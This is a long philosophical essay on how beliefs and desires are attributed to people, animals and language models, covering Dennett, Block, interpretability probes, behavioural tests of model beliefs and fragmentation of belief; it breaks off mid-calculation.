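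Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a stricter rule, the unity condition, which says that we may explain what something does by beliefs and desires only if they bring together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. That sentence covers everything it does to get food, so attributing a desire for food adds nothing. Another animal hunts in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. These situations share only the fact that the animal can do something in them to get food, or that they resemble situations where it can. Attributing a desire for food to this animal is justified because it lets us predict that the animal will go after a rabbit, even if we can't say how.

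The thermostat fails this rule because "it closes the switch below 65 degrees" covers everything it does. Things can also meet Bennett's condition to different degrees, but some may not meet it at all, which seems right.

The condition also helps to decide which desire to attribute. A monkey that gives a leopard alarm may want the others to believe that a leopard is nearby, or may only want them to climb a tree. If it calls only when the call would send them up trees, the simpler desire is enough to explain its calls. But if it also calls when the alarm would lead them to do something else, such as move away from a thicket, then the calls share a broader effect: they get the others to act as if a leopard were near.

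### Whether useful predictions are true

A deeper objection is that an account of something can be useful for prediction without being true. Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) notes that, on Dennett's definition, anything qualifies as an intentional system when treating it as rational helps us to foresee what it will do, whether or not it really has beliefs.

Dennett replies that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but its success is an objective fact. In his view, a person has the beliefs that appear in the most predictive interpretation of her, and no further fact about her could show that interpretation to be wrong. He thinks the brain may well contain separate structures that correspond to our beliefs, but he considers this a second hypothesis with much weaker support.

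This becomes hard to accept when two interpretations are equally good. Dennett imagines that Brown and Jones attribute somewhat different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her behavior well over many years, and both allow for some errors. Then Brown predicts that she will kill herself, Jones predicts that she won't, and she does. Dennett says Jones may treat his error as noise, as Brown did when he wrongly predicted what she would order for dinner. If neither is more successful overall, there is no fact about which one described her real beliefs and desires. This goes beyond Davidson's comparison with temperature scales, since Fahrenheit and centigrade never lead to different predictions.

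Most people would think there was a fact about whether Ella wanted to die. Dennett concedes that the evidence would favor Brown in her last moments, but says it would come from details that neither interpreter could see from the intentional stance. That may be true of what happens in her brain, but if she had spent the week writing farewell letters, both interpreters could see that from the intentional stance, and Jones would have to dismiss the letters as noise too. Cases where two interpretations fit a whole life equally well are probably rare, and Dennett called radically different but equally good interpretations of human beings "practically negligible".

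The pedestrian network predicted destinations better than it identified false beliefs. Its belief estimates hardly affected its predictions, so it isn't a counterexample to Dennett. But an interpreter has to check how much of the predictive success is due to the attribution itself.

### One number for sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, designed a test of this kind for large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write text in response to instructions called prompts. They asked whether a single hidden number, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict how it would respond to 16 different prompts about the same case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

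- **Medicine:** whether a patient in a US health survey has chronic kidney disease.
- **Werewolf:** whether a certain player in this party game of hidden roles is a werewolf, given what another player knows.
- **Social science:** which of two versions of a survey experiment produced the higher average result.

For each case, one prompt asked for a probability and two asked the model to choose among five levels of likelihood. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One was a plain question, such as whether to screen the patient, and the rest added a threshold, a bet or a statement of how bad each kind of error would be. Smolin and Wilder tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra.

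The test would be worthless without limits on how the hidden number can relate to the answers. Suppose a model answers four yes-or-no questions about a patient with yes, no, yes, yes. We can record this as 0.1011 and adopt the rule that the answer to each question is yes if the corresponding digit is 1. This number reproduces all four answers, but we could construct such a number for any set of answers, so the emptiness problem recurs, this time because the rule is gerrymandered rather than the outcomes.

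Smolin and Wilder therefore impose two conditions, which Khurram Yamin and colleagues had derived from decision theory. The first, monotonicity, requires the model to become more likely to say yes to screening as the hidden number rises. The digit rule breaks this condition because, for the second question, it gives yes at 0.0100, no at 0.1011 and yes again at 0.1100.

The second condition is sufficiency, which means that the hidden number has to account for everything the answers have in common. Once we know the number, learning that the model recommended screening should not help us further predict whether it will accept a bet that the patient is ill.

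Within these limits, they chose a very simple rule for decisions. If the odds of something are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, then:

odds of a yes = (odds of the hidden number ÷ odds of the threshold)ᵇ

The threshold is the degree of belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and b measures how sharply its behaviour changes there. With a threshold of 0.2, for example:

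| Hidden degree of belief | Chance of a yes if b = 3 | Chance of a yes if b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 31% |
| 0.2 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 63% |

They also tried more flexible curves, and two hidden numbers instead of one. Neither improved the predictions noticeably.

### How well the number predicted

For each model and domain, Smolin and Wilder fitted the thresholds and the other settings on most of the cases and set aside a fifth for testing. On the test cases, they estimated the hidden number from the three reports of likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also estimated it from the decisions and used it to predict the reports. They scored the predictions by how often they put two cases in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95 and accounted for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation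 in the models' answers. Predictions for the weaker models scored much lower, and accuracy generally rose with a model's capability.

In these tests, the observer had already seen how the model handled each kind of decision in other cases. A harder test was to fit the rule on two ways of framing a decision and predict the third, to do the same with domains, or to do both at once. For the most capable models, the ranking scores stayed close to 1, and the predictions still accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation. Accuracy dropped considerably for the weaker models. The harder test bears on Goodman's problem because a rule that suited only the kidney cases would probably fail on Werewolf, although no test can exclude a rule that changes next year.

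The rule connecting belief to decisions carries over to a new domain, but the observer still has to estimate the hidden number for each case from some of the model's answers. For the best models, the stated probability alone was nearly enough, giving over 90 per cent of the predictive success of all the other answers combined. For weak models, it was a much poorer summary.

### The same decision in three framings

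Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. Suppose a bet gains r points if the patient has kidney disease and loses 1 point if not. For someone whose degree of belief in the disease is p, its expected value is:

(p × r) − (1 − p)

This is positive when p is more than 1/(r + 1). The threshold is the same in a prompt where missing a real case is r times as bad as screening a healthy patient. The third framing gives the threshold directly.

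| Gain from the bet, or relative cost of a missed case (r) | Equivalent threshold |
|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |

An agent that maximised expected value would make the same decision in all three framings. Of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder plot, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to this. Weaker models had different thresholds for different framings, and often accepted a bet only at higher confidence. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be aversion to risk rather than incoherence. As with Maurice, the answer depends on whether losing a bet counts as a different outcome from screening a healthy patient.

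Even in the weaker models, decisions in every framing varied with the hidden number. Smolin and Wilder conclude that these models can have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities. As people often seem to do, a model might judge one patient more likely to be ill than another without assigning a figure such as "20 per cent", and then apply different cut-offs depending on the wording.

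### Separate runs of one model

A language model's output is partly random, so the model can reason differently about the same case each time. Smolin and Wilder asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to think through 30 cases in each domain without having to give a probability. They collected five pieces of reasoning per case, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a single case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them.

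They then repeated the main test with answers from these runs. An observer usually predicted better from answers that followed the same reasoning than from answers that followed different reasoning about the same case, though the latter still helped. An interpreter predicting what a model will say next should therefore look first at the current run, but this doesn't settle whether the belief belongs to the run or to the model.

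### Beliefs without desires

Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. A simple medical calculator that estimated a patient's risk and applied the right threshold would pass the kidney test perfectly. Bennett would probably say that the language models do better than the calculator, because they respond to a long description in ordinary words and can handle cases about werewolves as well as cases about kidneys. But each decision is separate, so the models don't have to act on a belief over time or revise it when something goes wrong.

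All 16 prompts also concern the same unknown fact. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports a test on unrelated tasks, with predictions fixed in advance. The researchers trained some models to believe that they were worthless and others to believe that they were worthy. In the first four sets of models, the "worthless" ones were 12.5 to 15.3 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own. For other pairs of negative and positive beliefs, the difference was only 3.9 to 7.9 points, so the particular belief seems to matter. Other measures, such as confidence and giving up on hard problems, changed with any negative belief, so they are evidence only of a generally negative outlook. Contrary to the predictions, models with positive beliefs were more willing to accept an unfair share.

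Neither study attributes desires. In Smolin and Wilder's test, most prompts tell the model what to aim for, so the test measures how well it follows instructions more than what it wants. The exceptions are prompts that ask for a plain decision, such as whether to screen a patient, without giving a threshold. If a model recommends screening only when its degree of belief that the patient has the disease is at least 0.1, we might infer that it treats a missed case as nine times as bad as an unnecessary test.

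But that inference depends on how we measure the belief. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale of the hidden number by assuming that, on average, it equals the probability the model reports. Suppose a model reports 0.1 when its real degree of belief is 0.2. Its real threshold is then 0.2, and it treats a missed case as only four times as bad as a false alarm. Its decisions are the same either way, just as Ada's were under both accounts of how likely she thought her promotion was.

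## Evidence from an agent's inner workings

Smolin and Wilder used only a model's answers, but researchers can also examine the computations that produce them. We can rarely do this with people, though Lewis's interpreter could do it with Karl. If two attributions fit everything an agent would ever do, facts about how it produces its behaviour might still favour one of them.

### A machine that looks up its replies

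In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's replies all make sense. They gave the replies a personality by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha might say. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence. When the person answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

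The machine can reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, and he concludes that the machine has no mental states. The machine may type that it would love a cup of tea, and an interpreter who saw only the conversation would attribute the same desire to it as to Aunt Bertha.

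Block concludes from this that a certain kind of process rules out intelligence in the behaviour it produces, but he doesn't require intelligent agents to work as we do. If we traded with Martians and enjoyed their films, then discovered that their psychology was quite different from ours, it would be chauvinism to conclude that they couldn't think. Block objects to the machine because its processing is so simple, though he admits that he can't say much about what richer processing involves.

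Nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that 10¹⁵ English sentences of 20 words make sense and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible to refute a claim about what intelligence is. This is a good reply to someone who defines thought by behaviour. But no real agent could store that many answers, so an hour of sensible conversation on unexpected subjects is good evidence that a real agent is doing richer processing. Short conversations are much weaker evidence. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, a program of about 200 lines, fooled people by picking out key words such as "father".

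Dennett suggested counting sensible responses as intelligence only if the agent avoids a search that explodes in this way. Block answered that this is already a condition on inner processes, and he had set out to show that such a condition is needed. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. That is hard to accept if the programmers can record exactly what Aunt Bertha would say, unless typing out a stored reply is different linguistic behaviour from making the same remark oneself.

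### The shell controlled from Mars

In 1983, Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no brain, controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer stores a vast but finite list of what a typical human would do given each possible history and current sensory input. The body behaves just as a person would, but Peacocke thought it was a marionette with no beliefs or desires. His case suggests that the states that produce an agent's behaviour must be the agent's own.

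Byrne doubts Peacocke's verdict because shrinking the computer to the size of a brain and putting it inside the body shouldn't change our opinion about whether the body has a mind. Byrne seems right that the distance to Mars is a distraction, which leaves little reason for a rule about where the processing happens. The body is still a doubtful case because the computer uses a list, like Block's table but with movements instead of sentences. If the computer worked as a brain does, we could reasonably say that one thinker had a body on Earth and a brain on Mars.

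### The role of a belief

Functionalists offer a positive constraint. They hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause. On this view, an inner state is the belief that it is raining only if, roughly, the sight of rain tends to produce it, it leads to further beliefs, such as that the washing is getting wet, and it combines with desires to produce action. Functionalists accuse behaviourists of attributing mental properties to things that lack them, which Block calls liberalism in *Troubles with Functionalism*.

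The lookup machine has nothing that plays the role of a belief. Suppose Aunt Bertha believes that tea keeps her awake. This belief affects what she says about her evening, what she offers a late guest and what she advises a friend who can't sleep. It would affect them differently if she wanted to stay up. The machine gives the same replies, but they come from separate entries in its list. We could change its advice to the friend without changing anything else, because no single state produces all three replies.

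Block doubts that the right causal roles are enough for a mind, since a team of tiny people inside a robot's head could perhaps fill them all. But an interpreter who already takes an agent to have beliefs and desires can use causal roles to decide which ones to attribute.

### Opening up the dieter

The dieter who eats cake at parties and refuses it at home may be weak-willed, or she may want cake only at parties. Both readings fit everything she does. Imagine a robot with the same habits, so that we can open it. Inside we find a memory containing a number for each act in each place, and a selector that picks the act with the highest number. The robot could have either of two designs:

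- **Weak-willed:** the numbers favour refusing everywhere, but a separate circuit makes the robot eat at parties.
- **Party-loving:** the numbers favour eating at parties and refusing at home, and there is no separate circuit.

To find out which design it has, we reverse the order of the numbers in each place.

| Situation | Weak-willed design | Party-loving design |
|---|---|---|
| At home, before the change | Refuses | Refuses |
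| At a party, before the change | Eats | Eats |
| At home, after the change | Eats | Eats |
| At a party, after the change | Eats | Refuses |

If the altered robot still eats at parties, we have good reason to prefer the weak-willed reading. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which concerns what an interpreter can learn from the policy alone, because we have now also looked at part of the planner.

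But the inference works only if the memory is a store of goals. Our experiment can't rule out that the numbers record how much the robot wants to avoid each act, and that the selector perversely picks the act the robot most wants to avoid. As with the reversed dieter, we can reject this reading only by relying on a view of what desire is. Someone might also call the party circuit a second store of goals, containing a desire for cake at parties. That depends on whether the circuit plays the role of a desire. A robot that wanted cake would look for some if there was none on the table. If the circuit only makes the robot's arm reach when a cake is in front of it, it is better described as a reflex.

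Finding the word "goals" printed on the memory wouldn't settle the matter. Byrne imagines that you glimpse a rabbit on a walk, give no sign of it and soon forget. Even if a light-bulb marked "rabbit" had lit up in your brain, an interpreter who knew this might still be unable to tell what you believed. The bulb might also light up for hares, or when you only imagined a rabbit.

### Four standards for a belief

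In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that AI turns Lewis's imaginary task into a practical one, because we can know nearly everything about the computations inside an AI system. He calls the project of working out a system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes from its mechanisms and behaviour "propositional interpretability". He proposes a long-term aim of building a "thought log", which would list these attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a confidence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

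As a language model processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers often train a probe, a separate and usually much smaller program, to predict something from the activations alone, such as whether the sentence is true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief. An inner state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

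- **Accuracy:** the state is mostly right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- **Coherence:** the model's states for related sentences fit together.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of reading the state works across subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on the state to produce its output, as an agent relies on a belief.

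Requiring beliefs to be accurate resembles Davidson's principle of charity. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, as Lewis did, but it is hard to say which falsehoods a model trained on much of the internet ought to believe.

Coherence requires more than logical consistency, because degrees of belief should also obey the laws of probability. Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 0.7 to "Paris is in France" and 0.8 to "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". The two sentences are logically consistent, since both can be true, but the second can't be more probable than the first. The probe's reading should also stay the same when we rephrase a sentence, for example from "the cup is to the right of the dog" to "the dog is to the left of the cup". The probing method also has to work for sentences built from others with words such as "and" and "not".

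Herrmann and Levinstein found that real probes could fail badly on negated sentences. One probe, by Azaria and Mitchell, identified true statements of common facts with over 80 per cent accuracy. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy dropped to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after some training on other negations. The probe had therefore not found a general representation of truth.

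A state can also be coherent without being a belief. Being true in a certain novel is a coherent property of sentences, and a model could keep track of it without believing the novel. The other standards help to exclude such states. Herrmann and Levinstein insist least on uniformity, because they want it mainly so that a probe will work on new subjects. There is some evidence against uniformity, since Marks and Tegmark found that even positive and negative statements about cities could need different readings.

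To test whether a model uses an internal state as a belief, researchers alter the state and see what the model does. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If researchers shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using that state as a belief. Usually it is harder to predict what the model should do, because that depends on what it wants. A model that wanted to deceive us would also do better with true beliefs, but its answers would be very different from an honest model's.

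### A board inside the model

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models represent the world. One of their main examples is a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

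The probe's success alone doesn't show that the model represents the board, because a probe that had learned the rules could compute the position from activations that merely recorded the moves so far. So the researchers altered the activations to change the colour of a square, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The model also did equally well in games that began with an opening move left out of its training, which is hard to explain if it was recalling memorised games. Later work suggests that some of its success came from a collection of rules of thumb.

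Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about desires. Models that write software can break a task into steps, test their work and revise the plan, which looks like the pursuit of a goal. But the goal comes from the user's instructions, and small changes in wording can alter what a model does. Chalmers also sees a difficulty for probes, because researchers need to know which squares are really black to train one on Othello, and nobody has a similar record of a model's goals. The same content can also occur in different attitudes. If we find that a model represents an earthquake in a city, we still need to know whether it believes the earthquake has happened, is supposing so for the sake of argument, or is trying to cause one.

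### Whether inner readings depend on behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that we can't identify a system's attitudes from its inner workings without also observing what it does in many different settings. Their best example is the difference between believing something and accepting it, in Bratman's sense of treating it as settled for the purpose of acting. A woman who picks mushrooms may treat every unfamiliar one as poisonous without believing that they all are. She could have an internal state that marks a mushroom as poisonous, fits with her other states and makes her leave it alone. That state might do well on all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, especially if most of the mushrooms really are poisonous. To find out whether she believes the mushroom is poisonous, we have to change the stakes. If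 she would bet a small sum that it is harmless, she only accepts that it is poisonous.

Friedman and Duede also draw on an argument about neuroscience by John Krakauer and colleagues. Some fish use a weak electric field to find objects in the dark. Scientists had studied the fish's responses by applying electrical signals to the whole body. The scientists learned only by watching the fish hunt that such broad signals are mainly communication, and that prey produce narrow ones. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

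Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further and claim that findings about a model's mechanisms are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting its mental states. Friedman and Duede make the weaker claim that researchers can answer many practical questions, such as when to trust a model, from behaviour alone. They may be right, but answering those questions doesn't establish which attitudes the model has. Until someone changes the numbers in their memories, the two robots behave identically at home and at parties, so an interpreter who never looked inside couldn't tell them apart.

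Supporters of inner readings already rely on behaviour to some extent. Herrmann and Levinstein test whether a model uses a representation by looking at the model's output, and Chalmers thinks a tendency to act on a desire is part of having it. Friedman and Duede's objection therefore counts mainly against probes that researchers test on a narrow set of sentences. A probe could even help with the mushroom case, if we could read the woman's inner state while varying the stakes. We might find that it represented the mushroom as poisonous when she was deciding whether to eat it, and as probably harmless when she was only placing a bet.

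## Opposed motives in different situations

Derek pays for his friends' meals and never asks them to repay loans. At work, he gives nothing when colleagues collect for a leaving present. His friends say he likes to share what he has, but his colleagues say he likes to keep it. We can't examine and alter Derek's inner workings as we could with the dieting robots, so we have to work out what he wants from what he does and says.

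Nothing here is logically inconsistent, since a man can give in one place and refuse in another. Derek isn't ambivalent either, because he never seems torn between giving and refusing. But his friends and his colleagues can't both be right about what he wants in general.

### Six attributions for one man

Derek may have a single desire but different beliefs about the people around him. If he wants to help people who are short of money, and thinks his friends are but his colleagues aren't, he will be generous to his friends and not to his colleagues. He could also behave this way because his options differ, for example if he carries cash only in the evenings. Or he may have a conditional desire to be generous to people he is close to, whether or not they need it. His desire may also have changed. If his friends' stories are several years old, he may have become mean to everyone since then.

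Fragmentation is the hypothesis that one agent has several separate bodies of belief or desire, active in different situations. If Derek is fragmented, one set of attitudes is active at the office and another among his friends. He could also want to be generous everywhere but fail to give at work by mistake, perhaps because collections there arrive by email and he forgets them. Or he may have no settled desire about money, and give or refuse according to his mood.

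To test these attributions, imagine that Derek's close friend Ruth, who earns a good salary, joins his firm. Her new colleagues send round an email to collect money for her wedding present.

| Attribution | Ruth's collection | Someone points out the conflict | The old situations recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| One desire, different beliefs | Gives nothing, because she is well paid | Sees no conflict, but starts giving if he learns that a colleague is poor | Acts as before while his beliefs stay the same |
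| Conditional desire | Gives, because she is a friend | Sees no conflict, and a colleague's poverty makes no difference | Acts as before |
| Changed desire | Gives nothing | Says that he used to be generous | Is now mean with friends too |
| Fragmentation | Gives nothing, but buys her dinner that evening | Is surprised, and may resolve to change | Acts as before, perhaps even after resolving to change |
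| Error | Forgets, but gives if someone reminds him | Is embarrassed and glad of a reminder | Gives at work once the reminders start |
| No settled desire | Could do either | Explains himself differently on different days | Acts unpredictably |

Derek's reaction to hearing about the conflict is the weakest of these tests, because people are good at inventing reasons. *The Fragmentation of Belief* (Bendaña and Mandelbaum, 2021) describes an experiment in which people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters then sometimes showed them the face they had rejected and said it was the one they had chosen. Most people didn't notice the switch and explained why they had preferred that face.

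### Cheating and talking at table

Psychologists have studied this kind of unevenness since the 1920s, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May tested the honesty of schoolchildren. Time's *Cheater Children* reported May's tests on 245 pupils at a public school in Manhattan. When teachers watched so closely that cheating was almost impossible, 3 per cent of the pupils cheated. When the teachers left the room or stopped paying attention, the cheats used the opportunity. A child who wants a good mark and fears punishment will copy only when nobody is looking, so the result favours an explanation based on one desire with different options rather than two desires.

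Differences between less closely related situations are harder to explain in this way. Mischel (2004) reports in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person* that researchers from Hartshorne and May onwards expected a child who was more conscientious than others in one situation to be more conscientious in most. They measured this with correlations, where 1 means that children's scores in one situation perfectly predict their scores in another, and 0 means that they don't help predict them at all.

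In 1929, Theodore Newcomb published a study of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, based on daily records of behaviour such as how much each boy talked at table and how often he played alone. The average correlation between situations was about 0.14, so the boys' behaviour in one situation typically accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in their behaviour in another. The result shocked Newcomb, who eventually turned from personality to social psychology. Later researchers kept finding low correlations, though Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, note that they are usually above zero.

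Low correlations between single situations are compatible with large, stable differences between people. If r is the average correlation between two situations, we can estimate how well a person's average over k situations will correlate with her average over k similar ones:

(k × r) ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For Newcomb's 21 situations, this is 2.94 ÷ 3.8 = 0.77. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency*, found a similar contrast in 3,512 reports from 42 people, about 84 per person, on randomly chosen occasions. Single responses were rarely very consistent, but people's average levels usually were.

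These averages count against the idea that people in general have no settled desires, but they don't show what Derek wants. If he gives on 80 per cent of occasions with friends and 10 per cent at work, and a colleague does the reverse, both average 45 per cent. An interpreter who knew only the averages would attribute the same desire to both.

Recent studies of honesty have found effects of both character and situation. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalysed 16 studies of dishonest behaviour to estimate more precisely the link that earlier research had found between a trait called Honesty-Humility and less cheating. Markowitz (2021) gave 114 people an opportunity to cheat for gain, in situations that either encouraged or discouraged it. Personality and situation both predicted who cheated, but the effect of personality differed between situations. Data from another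 5,757 people supported this. The finding suggests that a given situation doesn't raise or lower everyone's honesty by the same amount.

### If–then profiles

Mischel, Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright asked whether the differences in a person's behaviour from one situation to another might themselves be stable. They observed children aged 7 to 13 at a residential summer camp for children with behaviour problems, for an average of 167 hours per child over six weeks. They first asked children and staff to describe particular campers, and noted qualifications such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". From these they chose five situations. Three were provocation by another child, a warning from an adult, and temporary exclusion from an activity by an adult. The other two were a friendly approach from another child and praise from an adult.

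For each situation, the researchers calculated how far a child's behaviour was above or below the other children's average. This removed the effect of situations that make almost everyone aggressive. They then divided each child's encounters into two sets and correlated the child's pattern of highs and lows in one set with the pattern in the other. If the patterns were only noise, the correlations would average zero.

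| Behaviour | Average correlation, all five situations | Average correlation, three unpleasant situations |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal aggression | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Compliance | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Physical aggression | Not calculated | 0.32 |
| Whining | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Prosocial talk | 0.19 | 0.20 |

Most of these correlations are too large to be due to chance. The exceptions are those for whining and prosocial talk in the three unpleasant situations. Mischel and Shoda call such patterns "if…then…" profiles. When an adult warned Child 9, he was much more verbally aggressive than other children, but when another child approached him in a friendly way, he was less aggressive than average. Child 28 was most aggressive when another child was friendly, and not especially aggressive when an adult warned him.

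The results are evidence for attributions on which a person behaves in the same way when a situation recurs, and against those on which he has no settled desires. They don't show which of the stable attributions is right. Child 28 may want other children to leave him alone, which is a conditional desire, or he may want friends but think a friendly approach is usually a trick. Many of the correlations are modest, so much of what the children did remains unexplained.

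Mischel and Shoda also reanalysed observations of how conscientiously 63 Carleton College students behaved in classrooms, dormitories and the library. Students who considered themselves consistent were no more consistent across situations than those who didn't. But the first group's if–then profiles had an average stability of nearly 0.5, while the second group's were hardly stable. So if Derek says he is consistent, he may be right about his pattern, even though he treats friends and colleagues differently.

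In *Incorporating If . . . Then . . . Signatures in Person Perception*, Mendoza-Denton and Mischel found that ordinary observers who learned someone's stable pattern also used it to infer his motives, and judged his character by those motives. But Derek's friends and his office differ in many ways, so we can't tell from the pattern alone which difference matters to him. *Modeling the mind* describes a newer method, which measures how one person's behaviour varies with particular features across many situations. For Derek, we could vary how close he is to people, how rich they are and where he meets them. Ruth's collection is a small version of this experiment, because it combines a friend with the office.

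### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Sometimes the two situations differ only in how someone asks a question. In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic compared bets such as these:

| Bet | Win | Lose | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| P bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of $1 | (0.99 × 4) − (0.01 × 1) = $3.95 |
| $ bet | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of $2 | (0.33 × 16) − (0.67 × 2) = $3.94 |

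They expected people to choose the P bet, because winning is almost certain, but to put a higher price on the $ bet, because its prize is larger. Many people do this. Suppose a woman prefers the P bet but prices it at $3.50 and the $ bet at $5. If these prices express her preferences, she is indifferent between $3.50 and the P bet, prefers the P bet to the $ bet, and is indifferent between the $ bet and $5. By transitivity, she prefers $3.50 to $5.

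Economists were reluctant to believe this. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) reported experiments designed to discredit the psychologists' result, but the reversals persisted. They wrote that the data, taken at face value, suggest that "no optimization principles of any sort" lie behind even the simplest choices. This would mean that people have no settled preferences between such bets.

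A bias in pricing explains more. When people price an attractive bet, they may start from the amount they could win and not adjust enough for the chance of losing. If so, they should start from the possible loss when they price a bet that loses money on average, and reversals should occur with those bets too. The psychologist Lindman found reversals with both kinds of bet in 1971, using imaginary money. In a later experiment, economists had people value bets by stating a probability instead of a sum of money. This change and an allowance for randomness in people's choices together accounted for the reversals in the data from the experiment.

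But people probably won't correct this bias just because they notice it. In a related experiment, people priced gambles and also chose between each gamble and its average payout. Individuals' choices looked no different from random ones, and the gap between prices and choices remained even when people saw all their answers together and could change them. Perhaps many people have no settled preference between options so nearly equal, and their answers depend on how the question is asked. The average payouts of the P bet and the $ bet differ by only a cent, so this would be a much narrower conclusion than Grether and Plott's.

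An interpreter could also read the woman as consistent by treating winning a bet she chose and winning a bet she priced as different outcomes. But hardly anyone cares about that difference for its own sake, whereas many people care whether they are giving to a friend.

### Two maps of Princeton

Fragmentation offers a different explanation of inconsistency. Lewis (1982), in *Logic for Equivocators*, used himself as the example. He had believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. At least one of these beliefs had to be false. Lewis proposed that he had two overlapping fragments of belief, each of which was consistent. Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, fills in when each might have guided him:

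| | When he is on Nassau Street | When he is by the railway |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of Nassau Street | East–west | North–south |
| Direction of the railway | East–west | North–south |
| Are they parallel? | Yes | Yes |

Lewis counted something as one of his beliefs if it was true according to at least one fragment. He believed each of the three things, but not all three together, because no single fragment contained them all. He didn't draw absurd conclusions from the contradiction because people reason with one fragment at a time and so don't combine premises from different fragments. When Lewis did put the three beliefs together, he revised them at once and decided that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

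We might instead attribute to Lewis a single, inconsistent set of beliefs about Princeton's layout. Egan objects that it is hard to say how anyone would act on such a set. But Lewis acted sensibly, using one mental map in some places and a different one in others.

### Information for one task and not another

People can also have information they can use for only some purposes. A telephone directory and a reverse directory contain the same names and numbers, but only the second lets us quickly find out whose number we have. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, apply this to memory. Jack can't remember the name of the person in apartment 23-H. But if someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H. We can't explain both responses just by saying that he believes she lives there, or that he doesn't.

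Elga and Rayo's solution is an "access table", which lists the kinds of choice a person may face and the information she can use in each. One of their examples is a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups, but helps a sketch artist to draw a fat man with no beard:

| Task | Information she can use |
|---|---|
| Recognising the criminal | He had a thin, bearded face |
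| Describing him for a sketch | He had a fat face and no beard |

A second witness might pick out beardless men but describe a bearded one. "She believes both" is equally true of the two witnesses, so we can't use it to predict what either will do. We can predict that from the access table, which has to include tasks as well as places because a person can use different information for two tasks at once. In a case that Egan adapts from Robert Stalnaker, Ron plays chess expertly while giving his classmates sincere but terrible advice about their own games.

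To predict choices, we can replace each piece of information with a set of degrees of belief. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) develops such a decision theory, in which an agent maximises expected utility using the degrees of belief for the choice she faces. Suppose Derek wants to be generous to people who would be generous to him. Giving takes 2 points from his utility, and adds 5 if the other person would reciprocate. His degree of belief that Ruth would reciprocate is 0.8 in the evening but only 0.2 at the office.

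Buying her dinner: (0.8 × 5) − 2 = 2

Giving to her collection: (0.2 × 5) − 2 = −1

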